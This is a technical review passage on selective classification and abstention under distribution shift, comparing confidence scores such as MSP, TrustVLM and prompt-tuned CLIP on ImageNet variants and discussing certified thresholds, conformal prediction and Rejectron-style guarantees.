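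In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues tested MCM and ordinary MSP on clean images with CLIP ViT-B/16. Their AURC and accuracy figures imply a NAURC of 0.53 for MCM and 0.28 for ordinary MSP. On a larger CLIP, the score that Heng and Soh call MSP had a NAURC of 0.54, close to MCM's, while the margin had 0.25. The margin's lead on CLIP is therefore probably due mostly to bad scaling of the MSP score, and the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary MSP.

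### What counts as a shift for CLIP

A sketch is clearly unusual for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet photographs, but it may not be for CLIP, whose hundreds of millions of training images from the web may include sketches, cartoons and even some of the test images. Heng and Soh acknowledge that such training might reduce the shifts, so they also tested a ResNet-50. They still treat the variants as covariate shifts for CLIP because a user can add any missing class to the list of labels, so in practice the change is mostly in how the images look.

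In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, CLIP ViT-B/16 classified 66.7% of clean images correctly, 60.9% of V2, 46.1% of Sketch, 74.0% of R and 47.9% of A. Accuracy on R is high partly because that set has fewer classes. ImageNet-A is much more informative for this model than for ResNet-50, because CLIP classifies nearly half of its images correctly.

An image's appearance also affects how well CLIP recognises that it belongs to a known class. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based detectors of unknown classes, using different versions of ImageNet as the known images. Every detector did best with the original images, followed by ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Web-scale training therefore doesn't remove the effect of a shift, even though the exact limits of the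 training distribution are unknown.

### TrustVLM's second comparison

Dong and colleagues built TrustVLM to check each of CLIP's answers against images as well as text. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, and some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with images. In one example, the similarity gap between dogs and seaplanes was 0.13 for image-to-text comparisons and 0.29 for image-to-image comparisons.

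TrustVLM needs a few labelled images of each class, 16 by default. An auxiliary encoder turns them into vectors, and their average is the class's prototype, $P_k$. The best auxiliary encoder overall was DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. If CLIP predicts class $\hat{y}$, the confidence score is

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k + \cos\big(E(x), P_{\hat{y}}\big)$$

where $E(x)$ is the auxiliary encoder's vector for the new image. Suppose CLIP calls a dog a seaplane with an MSP of 0.8, and the image's similarity to the seaplane prototype is only 0.1. The total is 0.9. A correct answer with an MSP of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.6 gets 1.2 and now ranks higher. CLIP's predictions stay the same, so any improvement comes from the ordering.

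The table shows the change from MSP to TrustVLM for CLIP ViT-B/16. AURC is multiplied by 100. The last column is the share of wrong answers that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of correct answers.

| Test set | Source of the prototypes | AURC | AUROC | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ImageNet | 13.9 → 13.3 | 0.810 → 0.831 | 73% → 64% |
| V2 | ImageNet | 17.9 → 17.4 | 0.805 → 0.822 | 71% → 65% |
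| V2 | V2 | 18.0 → 17.7 | 0.797 → 0.813 | 72% → 66% |
| Sketch | ImageNet | 29.5 → 29.0 | 0.808 → 0.824 | 70% → 66% |
| Sketch | Sketch | 30.0 → 28.1 | 0.807 → 0.844 | 71% → 59% |
| R | ImageNet | 7.55 → 7.49 | 0.875 → 0.877 | 59% → 58% |
| R | R | 7.44 → 7.21 | 0.875 → 0.880 | 60% → 58% |
| A | ImageNet | 31.6 → 32.4 | 0.761 → 0.759 | 78% → 77% |
| A | A | 29.0 → 27.4 | 0.767 → 0.792 | 77% → 70% |

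MSP's own figures differ slightly within a variant because the images that form the prototypes leave the test set.

The rows with ImageNet prototypes are the fairer test for someone who has labels only for ordinary photographs. In them, TrustVLM clearly helps on V2 and Sketch, makes almost no difference on R, and is slightly worse than MSP on A by both AURC and AUROC. Dong and colleagues call its performance here leading overall, which is true of the average but not of ImageNet-A.

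The larger gains on Sketch and A require labelled images from the shifted set. Sketch needs 16 images for each of 1,000 classes, or 16,000 labelled sketches. Someone with that many could also use them to compare scores directly or set a threshold.

Many accepted answers are still wrong even where the gains are clear. On Sketch with ImageNet prototypes, a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers gives a selective risk of about 46% with MSP and 45% with TrustVLM, because more than half of CLIP's answers on that set are wrong before any are rejected.

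MSP was the strongest of the simple baselines on all four variants. On ImageNet-R, for example, its AURC was 7.4, compared with 8.0 for entropy, 11.0 for MCM, 13.8 for the maximum logit and 16.1 for energy. DOCTOR, which uses all the softmax probabilities, nearly matched MSP at 7.5. The comparison doesn't include the logit margin, so we can't tell whether a better logit-based score would match TrustVLM without labelled images.

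TrustVLM helps weaker models more. On Sketch, it raised AUROC by 6.5 points for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, 3.6 points with ViT-B/16, and 0.5 points for the more accurate SigLIP. Shin and Kim similarly found that CANARY's gains were largest on networks where MSP was poor.

The best weighting of the two comparisons also depends on the dataset. Doubling the weight of the image comparison raised AUROC from 0.951 to 0.980 on a set of flower photographs but lowered it from 0.821 to 0.798 on a set of cars. Dong and colleagues keep the weights equal to avoid tuning them for each dataset.

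### Tuning the prompts on a few labelled images

*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the text side of CLIP instead. It replaces the words before each class name with 16 vectors and trains them on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. This is ordinary prompt tuning (CoOp) with an added attempt to teach the model to recognise unreliable images.

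For each training image, the method takes several random crops and compares each one with the description of the true class. The most similar crop serves as a normal example, and the least similar, which might show only background, serves as an example the model should be unsure about. Training makes the least similar crop more similar to a set of "negative" prompts, which name no class, and less similar to all the class descriptions. After training, the confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the real classes.

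The table compares CoOp with the new method at 16 images per class, again with AURC multiplied by 100.

| Test set | AURC | AUROC | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.4 → 10.1 | 0.828 → 0.831 | 69% → 68% |
| R | 6.5 → 6.3 | 0.883 → 0.884 | 58% → 56% |
| A | 28.4 → 28.0 | 0.772 → 0.774 | 76% → 74% |
| Sketch | 10.5 → 10.1 | 0.829 → 0.840 | 68% → 68% |

The improvements over CoOp are small, and most of the benefit comes from prompt tuning itself. With four images per class, the negative prompts and their losses raised AUROC on clean images only from 0.824 to 0.825.

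The paper's gains over untuned CLIP look much bigger because its baseline is weak. On clean images, the baseline has an AURC of 20.7 and an AUROC of 0.697, nearly the same as Dong and colleagues' results for MCM. Ordinary MSP on the same model has an AURC of 13.9 and an AUROC of 0.810. The tuned model's AUROC of 0.831 is therefore about 13 points above the paper's baseline but only about 2 points above untuned CLIP with a sensible temperature.

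The Sketch results are not credible evidence about sketches. They nearly repeat the clean results for all the tuned methods, and the AURC figures imply an accuracy of 72%, the same as on clean images. The same CLIP gets 46% on Sketch without tuning, and the best of more than 20 methods in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* gets 52%. It is also unclear from the paper whether the tuning images for each variant came from ImageNet or from the variant itself. This matters because few-shot training made CLIP more sensitive to changes in how images look in the benchmark of unknown-class detectors.

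All the tuned methods did much worse on ImageNet-A. For the new method, AUROC fell from 0.831 on clean images to 0.774, and AURC rose from 10.1 to 28.0. Lower accuracy explains most of the rise in AURC. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from 72% to about 51%, and AURC would have reached about 23 even if NAURC had stayed at its clean value. ImageNet-A's photographs are unaltered, although Zeng and colleagues attribute the worse performance to vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Untuned CLIP's AUROC under MSP fell by a similar amount, from 0.810 to 0.761, so tuning is not the main cause.

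### Prompt tuning at test time

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each new image, without labels. It creates many altered copies of the image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and changes the prompt to make the average prediction on them more confident. This raises confidence whether the answer is right or wrong, so it tends to make CLIP overconfident.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues compared TPT with two methods meant to limit this problem. C-TPT spreads the text vectors of different classes apart. Their own method, TCA, also adds visual attributes that a language model suggests for each class, and keeps descriptions of the same class close together. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error, in percentage points, for ViT-B/16 starting from one phrase.

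| Method | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 60.8%, 3.0 | 46.1%, 5.0 | 74.0%, 3.6 | 47.8%, 8.6 |
| TPT | 63.0%, 11.1 | 47.5%, 16.1 | 76.7%, 4.4 | 52.6%, 16.4 |
| C-TPT | 62.7%, 6.2 | 47.9%, 7.4 | 76.0%, 1.5 | 51.6%, 8.2 |
| TCA | 59.9%, 5.0 | 45.1%, 8.6 | 72.8%, 5.1 | 47.0%, 8.6 |

TPT made CLIP more accurate on all four variants but worsened its calibration on all four, more than tripling calibration error on V2 and Sketch. TCA had lower calibration error than TPT on three of the four, but it was less accurate than untuned CLIP on all four and no better calibrated. When TCA started from four phrases and averaged the results, calibration error was lower than without tuning on V2, Sketch and A, falling from 9.7 to 4.8 on Sketch, but accuracy was still slightly lower on every variant.

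C-TPT's accuracy gains may depend on the implementation. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* runs all methods in shared code. In its results, C-TPT was less accurate than untuned CLIP on all four variants, while TPT's gains closely matched those in the table.

These results don't show whether better calibration improved the ordering of images by confidence, because calibration error can fall while the order stays the same. TPT and its successors give each image its own prompt, so they can change the order, but only AUROC or a risk-coverage curve would show whether the new order is better. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reports a correlation of 0.916 between MSP and accuracy, measured across batches of images. A score could track batch accuracy this well and still order the images within each batch at random.

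### Higher accuracy or better ordering

A variant of TrustVLM shows how AURC can improve while the ordering gets worse. It uses the prototypes both to help choose the class and to check the answer. A further version also tunes the prototypes on the labelled images. The table gives the results on Sketch with prototypes made from sketches. NAURC is calculated from accuracy and AURC.

| Method | Accuracy | AURC × 100 | AUROC | NAURC |
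|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 45.7% | 30.0 | 0.807 | 0.32 |
| TrustVLM | 45.7% | 28.1 | 0.844 | 0.27 |
| Prototypes also help choose the class | 53.1% | 26.5 | 0.747 | 0.39 |
| The same, with tuned prototypes | 58.2% | 24.3 | 0.738 | 0.45 |

AURC improves with every row, but AUROC and NAURC are best for plain TrustVLM and clearly worse for the two more accurate versions. Dong and colleagues suggest that the mistakes that remain as accuracy improves have confidence scores close to those of difficult images the model gets right. Another likely cause is that the image comparison is no longer an independent check once it has helped choose the answer.

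For the few-shot detector, most of the benefit also comes from higher accuracy. Its AURC is 28.0 on ImageNet-A and 6.3 on ImageNet-R, compared with 31.6 and 7.5 for untuned CLIP with ordinary MSP. If NAURC had stayed the same, the higher accuracy would have produced about two-thirds of the reduction on ImageNet-A and three-quarters on ImageNet-R. This split is approximate because the figures come from two papers and NAURC tends to improve with accuracy. AUROC rises by only about 1 point on each set, so the ordering of predictions improves a little at most.

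## Setting an acceptance threshold for shifted images

Once a user has chosen a confidence score, the remaining step is to set a threshold, usually with only labelled photographs to go by.

### Certifying a threshold on labelled images

The tester holds out labelled images that the network did not train on and applies one threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the classifier accepts $m$ of these images and gets $k$ of them wrong. The ratio $k/m$ estimates selective risk, but it may be low by luck. The tester therefore computes an upper bound, which is the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce so few errors. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, the bound is the value $b$ that solves

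$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\, b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors when the true error rate is $b$. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. If 59 accepted images contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 4.95%, which is enough to certify a rate below 5%. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would make no errors on 59 accepted images only 4.8% of the time.

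A tester who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes has 20 chances to find one that passes by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. The table shows how many accepted images a certificate requires at 95% confidence.

| Target error rate | One threshold, no errors | One threshold, one error | 20 thresholds, no errors |
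|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 117 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 297 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |

The tester has to label more images than this, because the classifier abstains on some. At 60% coverage, getting 59 accepted images means labeling about 100.

*ShiftGuard* gives a full example using a small network on CIFAR-10. Its 315 rules combine five scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes, so each bound uses $\delta = 0.05/315$. With 1,000 labelled images, one entropy threshold accepted 846, of which the network misclassified 15 (1.8%). The corrected bound on the error rate is 4.03%, which meets a 5% target. The bound would have been about 2.7% for a single threshold fixed in advance. On 10,000 test images from the same source, the rule accepted 84.8%, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. The certified rule accepted only 80.6% of the test images when chosen with 500 labels and 70.8%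 with 250, because a smaller sample can certify only a stricter threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this kind of guarantee to deep networks in 2017. Their algorithm sorts the labelled images by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold. It tests the middle image's score first, then moves to a lower threshold if the bound is under the target and a higher one if not. With about 25,000 labelled ImageNet images it tries only 15 thresholds, so it divides $\delta$ by 15. Their 2% guarantee at nearly 60% coverage was for top-five answers. For top-one answers, a ResNet-50 covered 25.9% of the test images with a 2% target, 48.8% with a 5% target and 65.0% with a 10% target. Across 26 combinations of network, task and target, the error rate on the half of the images held out for testing never exceeded the certified bound.

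Their proof has a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every step after the first depends on the errors already counted. Dividing by 15 may therefore be slightly too lenient. *Learn then Test* (2021) avoids this by fixing a grid of 1,001 thresholds beforehand and testing each as a separate hypothesis.

Some methods achieve higher coverage with a weaker guarantee, keeping the error rate under the target only on average over all the labelled samples a tester might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images. *Learn then Test*, which gives the stronger guarantee, was the most conservative of the three methods compared. Someone who sets a threshold once, from one sample, has good reason to accept lower coverage for the stronger guarantee.

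Proving that no threshold works is a different task. A vendor might claim that some setting of its classifier answers 90% of images with at most 10% error, and showing that one threshold fails leaves the vendor free to name another. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, analyse an audit that rejects the claim only if every permitted rule fails its own test. This needs no correction for the number of rules, because a true claim has one fixed rule behind it and the audit errs only if that rule fails. It does need more data as the rules become more flexible. If a rule may accept up to $K$ separate ranges of the score, the required coverage is $\kappa$ and the true risk exceeds the target by $\gamma$, the sample has to grow roughly as

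$$\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{K}{\gamma^2}$$

They prove that no valid audit can do much better when $K$ is large and $\gamma$ is small. A claim is easier to refute when coverage is high, because the vendor has less choice about which images to leave out.

### The assumption that fails under shift

Here are invented counts for one threshold, set on clean images and then applied to new ones.

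| | Clean images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 600 | 400 |
| Errors among the accepted | 12 | 60 |
| Coverage | 60% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 15% |

The counts on clean images give an upper bound of about 3.2% on the error rate at 95% confidence. This bound holds only for images drawn from the same population, so it doesn't apply to the shifted images.

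A user without labels can measure a fall in coverage from 60% to 40%, but not a rise in the error rate on accepted images from 2% to 15%. The fall in coverage is a useful warning, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate the error rate, because coverage could fall just as far while the error rate stayed at 2%. Coverage might not fall at all if the network is as confident on sketches as on photographs.

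### Thresholds from clean images on the four variants

The clearest measurements of threshold transfer on the ImageNet variants come from conformal prediction, which answers with a set of classes. The simplest version includes every class whose softmax probability reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$C(x) = \{k : p_k(x) \ge \tau\}$$

The tester chooses $\tau$ on labelled images so that the prediction set contains the true class for, say, 90% of them. Researchers call this share "coverage", but that word also means the share of images that a selective classifier answers, so "inclusion rate" is clearer.

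Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, set $\tau$ for a ResNet-50 using 25,000 clean images and a target inclusion rate of 90%. The actual rate was 81% on ImageNet-V2, 50% on ImageNet-R and 3% on ImageNet-A. Even on V2, the sets missed the true class almost twice as often as the target allowed. Set size gave little indication of these failures, since the sets averaged 3.4 classes on both R and A.

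*Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) reports 38% on ImageNet-Sketch with the same kind of threshold and the same 90% target. A second method, Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), reached 64%. APS adds classes from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold, so the set grows if a sketch makes the network spread its probability over more classes.

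Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, found APS even more robust. With large pretrained models such as CLIP, APS met or nearly met its target on all four variants, while the simple threshold often fell short. But its sets were large. For untuned CLIP, they averaged 19.2 classes over the ImageNet versions, compared with 7.7 for the simple threshold. The difference from Yilmaz and Heckel's 64% may come from the models. It is also unclear from the paper whether each model's final layer was trained on ImageNet alone or also on the variant.

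Even a small shift can push the inclusion rate below the promised level. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports inclusion rates below the 90% target in nearly all cases on alternative ImageNet test sets. With a ResNet-50 and the simple threshold, inclusion fell short for every type of corruption in ImageNet-C, even at the mildest level. Vision transformers did better. With a variant of APS that penalises large sets, they mostly stayed within a few points of the target up to the middle level.

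These results are indirect evidence about abstention, because the inclusion rate is an average over all images, while selective risk counts only the accepted ones. Suppose a classifier's sets contain the true class for 900 of 1,000 images, which meets the guaranteed rate of 90%. The classifier answers only when its set contains a single class, which happens for 500 images. If all 100 misses are among those 500, selective risk is 20%.

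*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) tests an acceptance threshold on questions about pictures. It sets the threshold on ordinary validation questions for a target risk of 1%, then tests it on mixtures with growing shares of questions from a different source. Risk moved away from the target when the confidence score was the model's top probability. It stayed closer to 1% when the score came from a model trained to predict which questions its peers would get wrong. Training the confidence score can therefore keep risk closer to the target under shift, but it doesn't guarantee that the target will be met.

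### Remedies and what each one needs

| Remedy | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certify again on the new images | Labelled new images | Later images resemble the newly labelled ones. |
| Reweight the clean images | Labelled clean images, unlabelled new ones | The clean set contains every kind of new image. |
| Estimate accuracy without labels | Labelled clean images, unlabelled new ones | Confidence relates to accuracy as it did on clean images. |
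| Adjust conformal sets | Labelled clean images, unlabelled new ones | The network becomes less certain as the shift grows. |

Labelling new images is the most dependable remedy. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) set a conformal threshold on 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2 and tested it on the other 5,000. The prediction sets contained the correct label as often as intended, although the network was trained on the original ImageNet. The network doesn't need retraining, because only the threshold has to be set on images from the new population.

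New labels may also show that the target cannot be met. If a tester labels 1,000 sketches and tries 20 thresholds, a strict threshold might accept 200 sketches with three errors. The observed error rate is 1.5%, but the upper bound, corrected for trying 20 thresholds, is 5.8%, so the threshold fails even a 5% target. The tester then has to label more sketches or set a higher target.

Reweighting reuses the clean labels. If $q(x)$ is how common image $x$ is among the new images and $p(x)$ how common it was among the clean ones, each clean image gets the weight $w = q/p$. The estimated risk is the total weight of the accepted errors divided by the total weight of all accepted images. Suppose the 600 accepted clean images were 500 clear photographs with two errors and 100 cluttered ones with ten. If cluttered photographs become five times as common relative to clear ones, the estimate is

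$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 10 \times 5}{500 \times 1 + 100 \times 5} = 5.2\%$$

instead of 2%. The unequal weights also make the estimate noisier, about as noisy as one from 333 equally weighted images.

Reweighting the clean images could work for ImageNet-V2, where the new images are photographs in a slightly different mix. It probably fails for ImageNet-Sketch, because the few clean images that resemble drawings would receive very large weights. Yilmaz and Heckel argue that covariate shift is not well defined for complex image datasets. Kasa and colleagues say the method's main obstacle is the difficulty of estimating the weights.

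The third remedy starts from confidence scores on unlabelled images. Yilmaz and Heckel describe a method by Garg and colleagues that chooses a threshold so that the share of clean images scoring above it equals the network's clean accuracy. If accuracy is 80%, the threshold might be an MSP of 0.55, which 80% of clean images exceed. If 62% of the sketches exceed 0.55, the estimated accuracy on sketches is 62%. Yilmaz and Heckel say the method gave the best results of its time over a range of shifts.

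A user can learn from such an estimate that the classifier makes many errors, but not where to set the threshold. If 380 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the user still doesn't know how many of those errors are among the 400 answers the classifier accepts. The user could estimate the error rate of the accepted answers as 1 minus their average MSP, but this requires MSP to be calibrated on the accepted sketches, which nobody can check without labels.

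The conformal adjustments also use unlabelled images. Yilmaz and Heckel compare the confidence scores of clean and shifted images. Suppose 10% of sketches have an MSP below 0.2, but only 2% of clean images do. Their method then sets the conformal threshold for 98% inclusion on clean images, which should give about 90% on sketches. It also makes a second estimate from the most confident images and uses the stricter of the two. On the ImageNet shifts they tested, this almost eliminated the gap for the simple threshold.

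Kasa and colleagues multiply every class probability by a factor based on the entropy of the network's outputs on the new images, so that more classes pass the threshold. A second version also updates the network to make it more certain about those images. The table gives the inclusion rate for a ResNet-50, followed by the average number of classes in a set.

| Method | V2 | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|
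| Threshold from clean images | 81%, 2.5 | 50%, 3.4 | 3%, 3.4 |
| Add classes until their probabilities total 90% | 88%, 11.7 | 69%, 20.9 | 14%, 12.7 |
| Entropy factor, squared | 91%, 7.6 | 72%, 23.3 | 27%, 15.1 |
| The same, with an updated network | 91%, 8.7 | 80%, 16.1 | 30%, 10.1 |

The adjustment restores the target on V2 but not on R or A. The method in the second row uses no labelled images and still has a higher inclusion rate than the clean threshold on all three variants, but its sets are far larger. A set of 16 classes may help a person labelling renditions by hand, but a system that needs one answer would have to abstain on most renditions.

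When the true label arrives after every prediction, the threshold can be adjusted to follow the shift. On a stream of ImageNet-C images with gradually worsening corruption, four of the five methods that use these labels reached 90% coverage, but their prediction sets averaged between 101 and 417 classes. Kasa and colleagues' label-free method reached 88% with sets of about 22 classes, compared with 59% for a threshold set on clean images and left unchanged.

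No method that sees only unlabelled images can guarantee its result in general. The 400 accepted sketches with eight errors and the 400 with 60 could be the same images with the same scores, differing only in their true labels. A guarantee requires an assumption that rules out one of these cases.

### Guarantees under arbitrary shift

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes a guarantee possible by assuming that the true labelling rule stays the same and belongs to a known, limited family of two-class classifiers. The test images can then be anything, even images chosen by an adversary. The learner gets labelled training images and unlabelled test images, and it may abstain.

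Their algorithm, Rejectron, works by looking for disagreement:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits the training labels.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training images but disagrees on more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the test images.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and search again among the images that remain.
4. Stop when no such classifier exists.

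The true rule also fits the training labels, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. Once the search fails, $h$ can differ from the true rule on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test images that it still classifies. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test images, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The abstentions rarely affect ordinary images, because every candidate agrees with $h$ on the training set.

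Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the learner needs both abstention and the unlabelled test set. A learner that cannot abstain would have to guess on images unlike any it had seen, and if it had no access to the unlabelled test set, an adversary could find one confident mistake and send it a thousand times. A fixed threshold on MSP would accept all thousand copies because it is applied to each image separately. Rejectron can detect that an alternative classifier disagrees with its own on a large part of the test set. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend the same idea to sequences of actions in *Learning When to Stop*, with the system stopping at the first step on which classifiers consistent with its training disagree.

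For $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled images, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ and uses

$$\epsilon^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Rejectron gives wrong answers on at most a fraction $2\epsilon^{*}$ of the test images and abstains on at most a fraction $\epsilon^{*}$ of images from the training distribution. The value of $\epsilon^{*}$ depends on $d$, the VC dimension of the classifier family, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$, a million training images and a million test images, $\epsilon^{*}$ is about 3.4% at 95% confidence. Deep networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the bound is useless for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

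The error guarantee limits generalised risk, which is the share of all test images that the classifier answers wrongly and the quantity that AUGRC averages over coverage levels. It does not limit selective risk, the share of the classifier's answers that are wrong. If the classifier answers 10% of the test images and half of those answers are wrong, its generalised risk is only 5% but its selective risk is 50%.

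Coverage on the new images has no guaranteed minimum. Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that

$$\text{abstention on new images} \le \text{abstention on training-like images} + \text{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two populations are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With 3% abstention on ordinary photographs and a distance of 0.4, the classifier could abstain on up to 43% of the new images. Photographs and pencil sketches barely overlap, so the distance is close to 1 and the theorem permits abstaining on every sketch. Imperfect labels raise the price further. If even the best rule in the family errs on a share $\eta$ of the images, errors and abstentions together can't in general be guaranteed below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% for an $\eta$ of 1%.

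The other drawback is computation. Step 2 needs a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled set, which is intractable in the worst case even for very simple families. Kalai and Kanade use a weaker procedure that only has to handle one kind of error, such as false positives. They split the images by predicted class and, within each part, train classifiers to pick out images that clearly come from the new set. They also prove that no weaker procedure would suffice. Even for rules of the form "feature A and feature B and feature C", an efficient method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

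Assumptions about the training data make the task easier. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first such method for halfspaces (classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary) whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. It requires the training inputs to follow a Gaussian distribution, but photographs do not follow one.

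*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions on the training data, deciding whether to reject a whole test set is no easier than deciding image by image. The proof converts any efficient method for the first decision into one for the second, so the known obstacles apply to both, even for halfspaces. The paper also shows that an efficient method exists for halfspaces, with any training data and any shift, if the learner can, before seeing the test set, ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

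## Comparing the benchmark results with shifts met in use

Outside research, the images a classifier receives usually change because it is moved to another hospital, camera or sensor, and rarely because drawings replace photographs. Few studies have measured abstention under real shifts of this kind, and their results partly agree with those from the ImageNet variants.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

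Rabanser and Papernot tested a change of hospital as part of a general account of why selective classifiers fall short. If a classifier has overall accuracy $a$ and answers on a share $c$ of the images, a perfect ordering would make its answers $\min(1, a/c)$ accurate. The gap is the distance from that ceiling to the accuracy it actually reaches:

$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{acc}(c)$$

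For the ten invented images A to J, overall accuracy is 60%. At 50% coverage, the classifier gets 80% right and a perfect ordering would get 100%, so the gap is 20 points. At 70% coverage, the gap is 14 points (71% against 86%). The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap that is the sum of five terms:

- **Bayes noise.** Errors on the accepted images that even the best possible classifier would make, because the label itself is uncertain.
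- **Approximation error.** Further errors on those images because this classifier is not the best possible one.
- **Ranking error.** Accuracy lost because the score accepts some images with a lower chance of being right than others it rejects.
- **Statistical noise.** Chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test images.
- **Remaining slack.** Mostly imperfect training and distribution shift.

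The printed formula for approximation error needs a correction. If a classifier always chooses class 1 when the true probability of class 1 is 0.3, the formula gives an error of zero and the bound fails. Comparing the classifier with the best possible one, as the paper's explanation describes, fixes the formula.

Even then, the terms are not shares of the gap, because they can add up to more than it. Suppose a classifier answers on half of its images and gets 8% of those wrong, 2% from Bayes noise and 6% from approximation error. If it would have gotten 3% wrong on the half it was most likely to classify correctly, the ranking error is 5 points. The terms add up to 13 points, but the gap is only 8 if the classifier's overall accuracy is at least 50%. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to single causes.

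Besides the corrupted photographs and the tissue scans from a new hospital, the paper tests a set of artificial points that were sheared, rotated and moved. The gap widened under shift in all three settings, and the paper concludes that abstention no longer separates the easy images from the hard ones.

The widening gap isn't enough to support that conclusion, because lower accuracy can also widen it. The results for the Camelyon17 tissue scans include accuracy-coverage curves but no AUROC, so they don't separate worse sorting from lower accuracy.

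### Why temperature scaling leaves the gap open

Camelyon17 has two classes, cancer or no cancer. With two classes and a logit margin $m$, MSP at temperature $T$ is

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A larger margin gives a larger maximum softmax probability at every temperature, so temperature scaling never changes how the images rank by confidence. It therefore can't narrow the gap at the new hospital, even if it improves calibration.

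With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change the order in which images rank by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Rabanser and Papernot argue that this affects very few images, because two images have equal MSPs only at isolated temperatures. But two images that swap places at such a temperature stay swapped until their MSPs cross again, so many images can still end up reordered. The gap hardly changed in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 tests. Choosing the temperature by AURC, however, helped Cattelan and Silva's EfficientNet-V2-XL a great deal, so the benefit depends on the network and on how the tester picks the temperature.

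Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most on CIFAR-100. These calibration tests used unshifted images, so they don't show whether averaging would also help at another hospital.

### New wildlife cameras

In 2024 Liang and colleagues tested a change of location with iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras. They used FLYP, then the top-ranked model for this dataset on WILDS, a set of benchmarks built from real shifts. The test set had 8,154 images from cameras in the training data and 42,791 from cameras in other locations. The table gives AURC times 100, first over all coverages and then averaged over coverages up to 10%.

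| Score | Known cameras | Known and new | Known, up to 10% | Known and new, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.0 | 10.1 | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| Logit margin | 10.2 | 10.0 | 1.63 | 1.84 |
| SIRC | 9.84 | 9.94 | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 15.3 | 10.7 | 6.40 | 8.16 |
| Maximum logit | 24.7 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| Energy | 29.9 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

Adding images from the new cameras barely changed the results for MSP, the margin or SIRC. These images make up 84% of the pooled set, so a large failure on them would have shown in the pooled results.

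Energy and the maximum logit are even worse choices here than on ImageNet. More than a third of energy's most confident answers were wrong. The margin's advantage over MSP in EVA's ImageNet results did not carry over, and the two scores are about level.

The threshold was less stable than the ordering. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) set a conformal threshold on iWildCam for prediction sets to contain the true class for 80% of images. Without a correction for the shift, average coverage over 30 trials was clearly below 80%. Reweighting the labelled images brought it back to 80%. Reweighting probably works better here than it would for sketches, because photographs from new cameras resemble those from known ones.

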